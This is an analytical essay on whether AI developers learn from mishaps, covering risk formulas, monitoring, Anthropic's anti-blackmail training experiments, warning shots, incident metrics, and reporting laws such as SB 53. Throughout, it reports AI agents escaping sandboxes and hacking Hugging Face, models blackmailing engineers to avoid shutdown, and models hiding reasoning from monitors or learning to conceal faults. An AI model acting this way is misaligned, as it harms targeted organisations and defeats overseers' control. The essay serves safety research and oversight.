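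In the formula P(1 − s·f), replacing a model mainly affects *s*, the share of major risk that shows up in small failures. Suppose *s* is 50 per cent for today's model, and each new model brings new causes of failure that account for 20 per cent of its major risk. Today's mishaps are then relevant to 40 per cent of the next model's major risk, 32 per cent for the one after that, and only about 20 per cent after four replacements. Each new model will have its own mishaps, so *s* need not shrink overall, but the developer has to keep learning from them just to maintain the same reduction in risk.

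### Early and weaker versions of a failure

Supporters of iterative deployment expect capabilities to grow in steps small enough that dangerous behaviour first appears in a weak form. Events at OpenAI in 2026 fit this quite well. An experimental model got out of a restricted environment to publish a harmless result, and other persistent agents later broke into Hugging Face. If most serious faults appear first in a milder form like this, *s* stays high from one model to the next.

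Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of OpenAI, agrees that early warnings are the biggest advantage of raising capabilities gradually. But he thinks they help only if the developer uses them to find the underlying problem. He objected that OpenAI had resumed using its experimental model with better monitoring, although the model would still try to get around restrictions. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions, but Mowshowitz doubted that forgetting was the problem, since the model seemed to put finishing the task ahead of what its users wanted.

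Much of what a developer learns also depends little on the particular model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts applies whichever model triggers the alert, and people who have practised stopping a test can stop the next one. Such habits mostly raise *f*, the fraction of the visible risk that the developer removes, and support the response claim. Good monitoring can also raise *s* by exposing failures that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

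The tools behind these procedures may become outdated, though. A developer may keep its monitoring rule for years and still have to rebuild the monitor every few months. OpenAI's August 2026 rules rely on automatic monitoring of what models write as they reason, which can't catch a plan the model never writes down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

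Some repairs seem to transfer between models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, and trained a model for about half an hour to test it. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

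If repairs become this easy, a developer can repeat them for every new model, and replacement matters much less for known faults. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the method raises *f* without changing *s*. A larger model also doesn't necessarily have new abilities, such as running for days without supervision.

### Corrections that leave the hidden faults

Developers can correct only the misbehaviour they detect, so repeated correction may leave models with mostly hidden faults. Suppose a model has 100 equally dangerous tendencies, of which testers can see 60, and the developer trains away 54 of those. This cuts visible misbehaviour by 90 per cent but total misbehaviour by only 54 per cent. Testers cannot see 40 of the remaining 46 tendencies, so *s*, the share they can see, has dropped from 60 per cent to 13 per cent.

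The model in this example is still safer than before, but the improvement would be smaller if some corrections had taught it to misbehave only where testers weren't looking. If 18 of the 54 corrected tendencies had only become hidden from testers, visible misbehaviour would still have fallen by 90 per cent, but total misbehaviour would have fallen by only 36 per cent. Mowshowitz suggests that when a model keeps trying to escape, the right response might be to abandon the training run and rethink the approach, because further correction could teach the model to hide its intentions. He admits that this currently looks like an unreasonable demand.

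Research on "unlearning" shows how a model can test well and still have a fault. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the individual neurons of models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer that looked only at the test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone. This is evidence about the models' knowledge, not their motives, and nothing suggests that they were concealing anything on purpose.

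Their work also suggests a reply, which is that whether something is hidden depends on the tools used to look for it. Examining neurons revealed something that the usual test had missed, and it also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other training had put into models. The argument is strongest against a developer that uses one fixed set of tests both to correct its models and to judge the result. A developer that keeps adding new kinds of inspection can raise *s* again.

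### Training Claude not to blackmail

The closest experimental evidence comes from Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from resorting to blackmail. In 2025 the company reported that, in fictional dilemmas, its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause and compared remedies.

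They considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough when models mostly chatted, but not once they could read a company's email and act on it.

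The obvious remedy was to train the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
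| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that included good reasons helped much more. The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, although the user had the dilemma and the AI only had to give thoughtful advice.

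The two approaches differed more on other tests. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits. The model trained on advice did better than the others compared on an older version of Anthropic's general alignment assessment. Released models showed much the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

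Other indirect methods also carried over. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefit of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to old safety exercises also helped, even though the model did not need to use them.

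These results support both sides. They show that a developer can find a remedy that works well beyond the failure it saw, but also that it could easily have stopped too early, since the narrow remedy brought the test score close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder for a developer to detect without much reducing it. In the formula, the narrow remedy lowers *s* and the broader one raises *f*.

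It is less clear whether the broader remedy will keep working. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also say their tests can't rule out situations where Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how an AI should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. So a developer that reuses last year's corrections on a new model can't assume they will have the same effect.

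Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey gave a more pessimistic overall judgement. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants and highlighted the ones that worked best, so one would expect a typical attempt to do worse. Lindsey's statement is probably the better guide to how much a routine correction achieves.

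### What the company learned

These experiments are about what models learn from training, not what companies learn from failures. A company can produce a well-behaved model by luck without knowing how to produce another, and it can learn a great deal from a model it never manages to fix.

Anthropic seems to have learned something about its methods in this case. It trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on imitations of the test. From Opus 4.5 onwards, it applied the broader techniques to every model it released. Kutasov and colleagues say the work has become a standard process. Staff propose a cause, test it with experiments, look for a remedy that also works on a test kept out of training, and watch for unexpected effects when they apply it at full scale. This process doesn't depend on a particular model, so it could still be useful after today's models have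 been replaced many times.

The process also has to handle other kinds of failure. The four incidents that Anthropic later assessed, in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems, did not resemble the fictional blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, which was part of the problem at OpenAI. So Anthropic may have become better at correcting its models' values but not much better at catching bad rewards or a misconfigured test.

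### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argue that small failures won't prepare anyone for the worst one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage done by today's models may give little idea of the damage a superintelligence could do.

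If they are right, *s* is close to zero for this part of the risk, however many mishaps developers have. A lot depends on how wide the gap is between an AI too weak to do anything frightening and one too capable to fail. Developers could cross a narrow gap between one model and the next without seeing a failed attempt, but if the gap is wide, or if AIs misjudge their chances, there should be many failed attempts first.

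The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI failures tend to be visible, at least for now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for a good moment. They used a message board that left a record, their target noticed them, and they gained nothing from the attack. Mowshowitz points out that many known escapes were discovered because the model was trying to report that it had finished its work. He considers this lucky and notes that people may not find out about escapes with other motives. A model that was better at planning would also have more reason not to reveal an escape.

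In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes a way to prepare AIs for "dangerous inputs", situations in which they could succeed in going rogue, without testing them there. He would first make sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and then try to make this good behaviour hold on dangerous ones. Anthropic's advice experiment offers modest support, because training in one kind of situation changed behaviour in a very different kind. But both kinds were safe to test, and nobody can check in advance whether good behaviour will carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones.

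Good behaviour in today's models doesn't settle whether lessons from them will hold for more capable ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from failures the way NASA did. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers worked out the probable causes, including a worn wire near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

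That description fits many of the patches of 2023 to 2025, but it is now partly out of date. Kutasov and colleagues tested rival explanations for blackmail before settling on one, and Lindsey's team investigates the causes of real incidents. Still, these investigations have not found causes as specific as a worn wire. Kutasov and colleagues traced blackmail to a gap in the training data, and they say they don't fully understand why their best remedies work.

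### Who recognises a warning shot?

People who expect to learn in time often say a "warning shot" will come first, meaning an alarming AI failure that does little lasting damage. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet, so what one person takes as a warning will look to another like a minor bug. Promising to worry once there is a warning shot is therefore circular, because an event counts as one only if it makes you worry.

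Branwen's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. People found its threats funny because it could not carry them out, just as they might laugh at a small child who threatens to kill someone. But people can laugh at the child because children reliably grow into moral adults, and people have no comparable reason to be confident about AI. Users made jokes and songs about Sydney, and the novelty wore off. Microsoft kept patching it, but Branwen thinks none of the patches fixed anything fundamental.

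He also describes how the fault itself could carry over to later models. Their training text included articles and posts about Sydney, and users reported Sydney-like characters in models from several companies. These reports are anecdotal, but Anthropic's finding that stories about good AIs improved Claude's behaviour makes it plausible that stories about bad ones do some harm. If so, publicizing a mishap could make later models behave worse, a risk that airlines don't face.

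People have interpreted the break-in at Hugging Face very differently. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many called it a warning shot, and that observers saw it as the first real case of a danger researchers had long feared. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly, and that panicked commentators had accepted the industry's account of its own power. Higgins is right about the restrictions, but his claim that the agents were not really "hacking" is hard to reconcile with their theft of another company's credentials.

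This kind of disagreement lowers *f* without changing *s*. The cause has surfaced, but people who see only a badly configured test will fix the test and leave the agents' behaviour unchanged.

However, a developer can learn from a mishap if the people who control its training and testing take it seriously, even if others don't. Higgins was unmoved by the break-in, but OpenAI paused training and Anthropic searched its own records. Engineers also get a detailed example they can reproduce and study, whatever the public thinks of it. Branwen's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a mishap will change public policy than to doubt that it will improve a company.

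Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with policy, and their example is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Governments did not ban such research worldwide, even though it might have caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similarly muddled response to an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed more capable AI to defend itself.

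They still think a near escape might teach a careful international coalition a good deal, and that warnings will help most if people prepare for them now. A developer can prepare on a small scale by writing down, before it releases a model, what behaviour would make it withdraw the model. If that behaviour then appears, staff will find it harder to dismiss as a bug.

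## How could anyone measure whether a developer has learned?

The most direct sign of learning would be fewer major failures, but these are too rare for a count to be informative. Suppose a developer can expect one major failure every two years. If failures are independent, the probability of having none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/2). A developer that has learned nothing therefore has a 22 per cent chance of going three years without a major failure. That probability falls to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after six years, and by then the developer will have replaced its models many times.

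A short clean record is still some evidence that a developer has learned. A developer that had halved its risk would have a 47 per cent chance of three clean years. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the developer had halved its risk or learned nothing should, after three clean years, be 68 per cent confident that the risk had halved.

### Counting small failures

Small failures are common enough to count, but the count means little without knowing how much the developer's systems were used. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents one year and 25 the next. If it learned nothing, the 65 incidents should divide between the two years roughly in proportion to use. The table compares the 25 incidents in the second year with the number expected on that basis. The last column, *z*, is the difference divided by the typical size of chance variation in such a count. Values above about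 2 or below about −2 are hard to attribute to chance.

| Use in the second year | Incidents expected without learning | Actual incidents | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 21.7 | 25 | +0.9 |
| The same | 32.5 | 25 | −1.9 |
| Twice as much | 43.3 | 25 | −4.8 |

The same fall in mishaps is weak evidence of improvement if use stayed level and very strong evidence if use doubled. If use halved, the developer may have got slightly worse.

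Use is also hard to define. It is natural to count a chatbot's use in conversations and an agent's in hours of work, but some hours are riskier than others. In OpenAI's hacking test, nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had ever solved. A developer could lower its failure rate per hour just by giving its agents easier work.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but often they aren't. If each underlying fault produced five incidents, the developer had eight faults in the first year and five in the second. *z* then shrinks from −1.9 to −0.8 with level use, and from −4.8 to −2.2 with doubled use. Whether a developer appears to have learned can therefore depend on whether repeats of a failure count as one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved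 question.

### When more reports are good news

Incident counts also depend on whether people report what they see. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher detected error rates in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and unit. She had expected to find fewer errors in the better-led units.

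The relationship became slightly stronger after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients did not explain the result. Another researcher, who had not seen the data on errors or leadership, then watched the units at work and interviewed nurses. He found that the units differed widely in how willing people were to talk about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

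Eight units is a small sample, and later research is less consistent. The systematic review *Psychological safety and patient safety* looked at whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. Only five of the nine relevant studies found a significant relationship, and the reviewers qualify all five findings. So a high number of reports doesn't prove that a team is good either.

Reports of failures can rise even as failures become less common. For example, a developer might have 100 failures one year, of which staff report 20. The next year it has 60 failures, and staff report 30 because they now trust that nobody will punish them. Reports have risen by 50 per cent while failures have fallen by 40 per cent. A regulator that fined the company for each report, or a board that tied bonuses to fewer reports, would discourage the reporting that made the company safer. In a 2025 talk,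 de Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, similarly warned that raw incident counts give managers spurious insights and perverse incentives.

### Better measures

Some measures more directly reflect what a developer has learned, but they all require information that companies seldom publish, and a company could manipulate any of them.

| Measure | Data it needs | How a developer could game it |
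|---|---|---|
| Recurrence by cause | The cause of each failure, coded under rules fixed in advance | Define causes so narrowly that nothing counts as a repeat |
| Time to detect and contain | When the failure began, when staff noticed and when the harm stopped | Start the clock late, or declare the failure contained too early |
| Share of strong fixes | Every fix the company promised, with proof that it is in place | Remove many trivial hazards and leave the serious one |
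| Unannounced drills | Realistic false alerts from someone outside the team | Warn the staff, or choose easy scenarios |
| Tests on withheld incidents | Incidents that the people who designed the fixes have not seen | Leak the incidents, or withhold only near copies of familiar ones |

Researchers should measure recurrence as repeat failures per unit of use, rather than as a share of all failures. If a developer goes from 10 repeats among 50 failures to 10 repeats among 100 over the same amount of use, its share of repeats has halved, but it repeats failures just as often and has 50 more failures of new kinds. Researchers should also classify each failure by both its immediate fault and the underlying weakness, because a patch may fix the fault and leave the weakness.

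The share of strong fixes is the earliest measure available because it doesn't require another failure. But a developer could remove many hazards without getting better at handling unfamiliar ones.

Drills test the response claim directly, and a developer can run as many as it likes, but the evidence still builds up slowly. Staff who handle 12 monthly drills perfectly could still have a true failure rate as high as 22 per cent and have been lucky. Drills are most useful when staff fail them, since one missed alert is enough to show a weakness, without any statistical analysis.

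Tests on withheld incidents come closest to measuring capacity. OpenAI twice judged its safeguards partly by replaying failures its staff already knew about, which is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle unfamiliar ones. An outside body could instead withhold some incidents, let the developer design its fixes from the rest, and then test the fixes on both groups. If a monitor catches 95 per cent of the familiar incidents and 60 per cent of the others, the gap shows how much of the apparent improvement is specific to the incidents its designers saw.

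The outside body would have to withhold every incident with a particular cause rather than pick incidents at random. Otherwise the designers will probably have studied something similar to each withheld incident. The body also can't withhold incidents that the developer discovered itself, so it would need to get incidents from elsewhere. For example, it could test OpenAI's monitors on Anthropic's incidents and vice versa. The results would also be imprecise, since a monitor that catches 12 of 20 withheld incidents could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 36 and 81 per cent.

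### Why average repair time is a poor guide

Software companies have measured their responses to failure for years, usually with mean time to recovery, the average time they take to restore a service after it fails. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič used simulations to show that this average and similar metrics are poorly suited to judging trends or making decisions.

He simulated an improvement that always shortened incidents at three companies. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes his finding that average repair time appeared to get worse in 38 per cent of the simulations for one company, 40 per cent for another and 20 per cent for the third. A manager who saw the average rise might well have abandoned a change that worked.

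The trouble comes from a few very long incidents. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, built a model from the figures for one of those companies. In the model, half of incidents end within about 70 minutes, but one in 20 lasts more than nine hours. The mean is about 153 minutes, over twice the median, and a single very long incident can change it considerably.

Benninghoff thinks it would be a mistake to abandon incident durations altogether. He used the geometric mean, which long incidents affect much less than they affect the arithmetic mean, and simulated how often a standard test would detect a real improvement.

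| Real cut in duration | Incidents before, and again after | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect enough data to detect a 10 per cent improvement reliably, but 80 such companies could together collect that much in one year.

There is much less public data on AI developers' faults. Anthropic published details of three faults in 2025 and three in 2026. If AI faults vary in length as much as Benninghoff's outages, the typical duration would have had to fall by about 94 per cent between the two years for the change to be statistically significant.

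A simpler and possibly more informative measure is who noticed an incident first. According to its *Incident Metrics*, the software company GitLab aims to detect more than 80 per cent of its severe incidents itself instead of hearing about them from customers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A company can't easily manipulate this measure by changing dates, though it could reclassify embarrassing incidents as minor.

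### Scoring OpenAI's timeline

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is detailed enough to score on two measures: how long detection and containment took, and whether problems with the same cause recurred. The table divides the events into two episodes. The first began when an agent left a note for others, and the second began when agents got onto the internet through the rebuilt package service.

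| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 12 May | 8 July |
| Security alert | 27 June (46 days later) | 19 July (11 days later) |
| Shut down | 5 July (54 days after the start) | 20 July (12 days after the start) |

Both times fell by more than three-quarters, but with only two episodes, that could be luck rather than learning. If the lengths of such episodes vary as much as those of software outages, a company that had not changed would show a fall this large about one time in five. The agents in July were also doing far more conspicuous things, so even an unchanged company should have noticed them sooner.

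The score also depends on what counts as detection. In late May, someone at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. If that counts, the company took roughly two weeks to detect the first episode, about as long as it took to detect the second. The time from noticing to shutting down still improved, from more than a month if one counts from late May, or eight days if one counts from the June alert, to about a day in July.

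Neither response time was short enough, since the agents had broken into Hugging Face within five days of getting out in July. A developer has to respond faster than its own agents act, so improving on its earlier record may not be enough.

Measuring recurrence can make a developer look better or worse, depending on how coders define the cause. Nothing recurred if the cause was the weaknesses in the package service, but the break-in was a recurrence if the cause was the agents' tendency to look for a way out when stuck. There is a good reason to prefer the broader definition, since it predicted what happened next and the narrow one did not. But OpenAI's engineers used something close to the narrow definition in early July, and by that standard their repair had worked.

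A larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its failures the timeline covers. California sued the company in November 2026, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state's attorney general that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents".

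These are allegations, and "lost control" could mean anything from a trivial slip to another break-in. But if the figure is right, the published timeline is a small and unusual sample. OpenAI might have contained most of the other cases within minutes, which would make its record look much better, or it might have overlooked them for weeks. Dates and causes for all eighty incidents would be enough to calculate recurrence properly and to detect a large change in response times.

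### What public databases hold

The AI Incident Database is the main public alternative to companies' own accounts. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that it began in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. The database accepts near misses as well as incidents that caused harm.

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University, warns that the database relies on journalism and so overrepresents incidents that attract attention. A near miss inside a company almost never reaches a journalist. Some entries cover a single event while others combine many related ones, which makes a count of entries hard to interpret. The database also doesn't record how much people used each system, so a rise in entries from one year to the next could reflect more failures, more use or more press interest.

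The database has a category that ought to help with recurrence. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a "variant" as an event with the same causes, harms and system features as an earlier incident. However, editors still decide by hand which incident each new report belongs to. Russo and colleagues worked with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and trained language models to suggest a match by comparing the wording.

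That should save editors time, but similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar causes. Inadequate testing may explain both a chatbot that praises Hitler and one that undresses people in photographs, although articles about them would read very differently. Two stories about offensive chatbots may also sound alike when the causes are unrelated. Counting recurrences requires knowing what went wrong inside the company, and news reports rarely include that information.

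### What the law makes companies report

Governments can demand information that journalists can't get. California was early to do so for the most advanced models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and lists incident reporting among their shared elements.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

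- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The term means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
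- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Only the fourth covers near misses, and only a narrow range of them. The state said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), as it killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The warnings in May and June were milder still. The law is meant to alert the government to serious risks, but its wording excluded the clearest example of 2026 and all the events that led up to it.

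Reports under SB 53 would also be of little use for measuring learning. A company must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to state the cause, how long detection took, or what the company changed in response. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so readers won't be able to tell which developers are improving.

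The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report and more time to report them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is just under 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for the law's stricter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied its definition to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amended version adopts California's definition, so it has the same gap.

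The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm done, so near misses don't count. The harms include death, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Reporting deadlines range from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for most other cases.

The European Commission's reporting templates have fields for more useful details: the start date, end date and date of detection, as well as a likely cause at first and a root cause later. Someone could use the dates to calculate how long detection took. Sidhu and colleagues point out, though, that "end date" might mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For ChatGPT's sycophantic update, those two days were probably close together, but Grok's fake images kept circulating long after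 xAI changed the tool.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely track them to detect danger. A duty to report every near miss would burden whoever has to read the reports. People might also report more honestly to a voluntary, confidential system like NASA's for aviation than under a legal duty that carries fines.

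The law may change. A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

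### A study to tell a patch from capacity

With access to the right records, researchers could test whether developers gain anything from a mishap beyond a patch. For the weeks after an incident, they would compare the rate of failures with the same cause to the rate of failures with other causes. The table uses invented rates, in failures per million agent sessions, to show what different kinds of learning would look like.

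| | Same cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 10 | 40 |
| After, if the developer learned nothing | 10 | 40 |
| After, if it made a patch | 2 | 40 |
| After, if it built capacity | 2 | 24 |

Comparing the number of failures that staff reported before and after a mishap would be misleading, because people look harder after an embarrassment. Unlike hospitals, AI developers can keep records of what their agents did, so researchers could run the same automatic search over the records from both periods. Anthropic did something similar when it searched its old test runs for break-ins. The search would miss some failures, but it should miss about the same share in each period, unless the developer has meanwhile released a model that leaves fewer traces.

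People outside the company would then sort the failures by cause, using rules they wrote in advance and without knowing which failures came after the incident. The researchers would count failures within fixed periods, which avoids the false appearance of learning that Bennett and Snyder found with running totals. They would also leave out the incident itself to limit regression to the mean.

Developers that had no incident in the same months would serve as a comparison, in case failures were falling everywhere because new models had improved. The researchers should also check again after six months. Staff frightened by a recent incident may be careful about everything for a few weeks, and until that caution wore off, it would look the same as capacity.

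Even then, a patch would be easier to detect than capacity. If each period contained exactly a million sessions, the fall from 10 to 2 would have a *z* of −2.3 and the fall from 40 to 24 a *z* of −2.0, which is barely enough to rule out chance. The second fall is a 40 per cent reduction in failures that the developer had never seen before, which would be a remarkable achievement. Detecting a more realistic 10 per cent reduction would take far more data.

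Major failures would be too rare for the study to measure. A developer might reduce unfamiliar small failures by 40 per cent without reducing the most dangerous ones. Researchers could partly address this by grading each failure according to the harm it might have done, since injury-free events in American mines predicted deaths when most of those events were rockfalls.

### Too few developers

Running more sessions makes each developer's results more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of developers in the study. Suppose five take part, and each is equally likely to do better or worse after an incident if nobody learns anything. All five would still move in the same direction one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

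Comparing practices is no easier. If three of six developers review their failures in a particular way and those three improve the most, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With even one exception, chance could easily explain the result. The three developers probably differ from the rest in many other ways.

The developers also influence one another. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, so a study that used Anthropic as the unaffected comparison would have understated what the industry learned from the event. Staff move between the companies too, taking their habits with them.

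Thousands of businesses build products on these developers' models, and pooling records of their incidents would help in the way Benninghoff suggests for software outages. The records could show which practices help a company notice and contain a failure. But most of these businesses don't train advanced models, so their records can't show how well a developer corrects such a model.

Researchers could also compare teams within one developer, since Edmondson found large differences between units of the same hospital. A company could introduce a new kind of failure review in half its teams, chosen at random, and in the other half six months later. With 40 teams, this would provide better evidence than any comparison of companies, but it would show only whether the review helps a team with its own failures. At OpenAI, lessons failed to pass between teams and between employees and executives,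 and a comparison of teams would not detect either problem.
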